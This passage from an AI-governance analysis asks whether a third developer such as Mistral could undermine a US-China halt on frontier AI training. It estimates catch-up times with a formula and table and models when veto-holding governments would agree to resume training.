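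China would want to know whether Washington would punish an ally that cheated. Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, writes that the United States last had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons after India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998. It lifted most of those sanctions in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Doubts that it would punish an ally have grown since. According to Chevreuil (2026), the second Trump administration has revived debate about "friendly proliferation", or letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had mentioned the idea in his earlier writings but said in office that Washington would "strenuously oppose" it. If observers doubt that promise, Beijing could reasonably doubt a similar promise to oppose cheating by a French AI company.

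### How soon a third country could catch up

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated from a comparison of existing models that the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. They added that nobody knew how much longer superintelligence would take.

The most likely candidate for frontier training outside the United States and China is Mistral, a French company. *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* ranks its models as the best outside those two countries, though somewhat behind the leaders. However, according to MeriTalk's summary, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 finds that the ability to produce advanced models is concentrated in the United States and China.

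Some developers publish their models' parameters, so a newcomer could download one of these open-weight models and train it further instead of starting from nothing. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. MIRI's draft would forbid members to add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model, but it wouldn't bind non-members. If Chinese companies kept publishing their best models until the halt, a non-member could start only a few months behind the best released models, though further behind unreleased ones.

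Mistral would also have enough chips for a serious attempt. It has borrowed $830 million to build a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia processors, according to the blog post *Europe Stopped Asking Permission. It Raised $5 Billion* (stephenvantran, 2026). Even if these were no faster than H100s, they could pass MIRI's main limit in about 20 hours. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the French site could match in 55 days at the same speed. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, needed less than a tenth as much compute and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. Mistral is probably at a greater disadvantage in data, algorithms and experienced staff.

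A developer short of chips can narrow the gap with the leaders in three ways, according to Epoch AI. It can improve its own algorithms and data, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of their models. Copying mainly helps it catch up, and it would have to improve faster than the leaders to overtake them. During a halt, however, the leaders would not be improving, so even slow improvement would eventually take the developer past them.

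If the newcomer starts with 1/g of the effective computing power it needs, and better algorithms multiply that power by a each year, it catches up after

t = log g / log a

years. Scher and colleagues' draft uses a value of 3 for a. A blog post that MIRI published a month later has the title *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Starting gap | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 60× a year |
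| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

The original estimate of a couple of years is consistent with closing a tenfold gap at the slower rate. The faster rate applies to matching abilities that another developer's model already has, so it shouldn't be used to estimate progress beyond the frontier, where there is nothing to copy. On this evidence, a well-funded developer with access to recent open-weight models might match the frontier in roughly six months to two years, and would need longer to pass it. An early embargo and an end to open-weight releases could lengthen these times considerably.

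Other governments would probably notice training at Mistral's data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, and Mistral's is larger than that. But the site is in a nuclear-armed NATO country, so forcing it to stop would be much harder than finding it.

### What a third developer would do to the two vetoes

A government that refuses to let training resume accepts a delay in order to avoid a catastrophe. Its refusal achieves less if somebody else is likely to train the same kind of model anyway. On the assumption that the outsider's project would be just as dangerous, a key-holder has reason to keep refusing only if

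(1 − u) × p × H > D + u × V

where u is the chance that the outsider trains such a model during the delay, p is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe, H is the harm from that catastrophe, D is the cost of delay, and V is what the key-holder loses if the outsider gets there first.

For illustration, let H = 1,000, D = 10 and V = 100. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% would consent once it saw more than a 27% chance that the outsider would succeed. One that puts the risk at 50% would refuse until the chance reached 82%. A credible third developer would therefore make both governments more willing to resume, but it could also divide them, because the less worried government would consent much earlier. If its rival still refused, it might prefer to leave the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that members who weren't sure they could stop an outsider might abandon the agreement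 and race.

The two governments might instead unite against the newcomer. MIRI points to rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, such as China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. A joint threat to cut off chips, trade and cloud access might well stop a small country.

Securing compliance would be harder if the developer were a French company such as Mistral. Beijing might suspect that Washington was letting an ally do what American companies couldn't, and MIRI itself warns that members could move secret research to countries outside the agreement. To prove its good faith, the United States would have to put pressure on Mistral. But according to Kaufmann, ASML has bought an 11% stake in Mistral, so that pressure would fall partly on ASML, whose machines are the most important ones to control under the embargo.

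If the United States or China wanted to resume training, it would have a reason to exaggerate the AI progress of countries that hadn't signed the agreement. The other would find the claim difficult to check, because those countries wouldn't have to admit inspectors.
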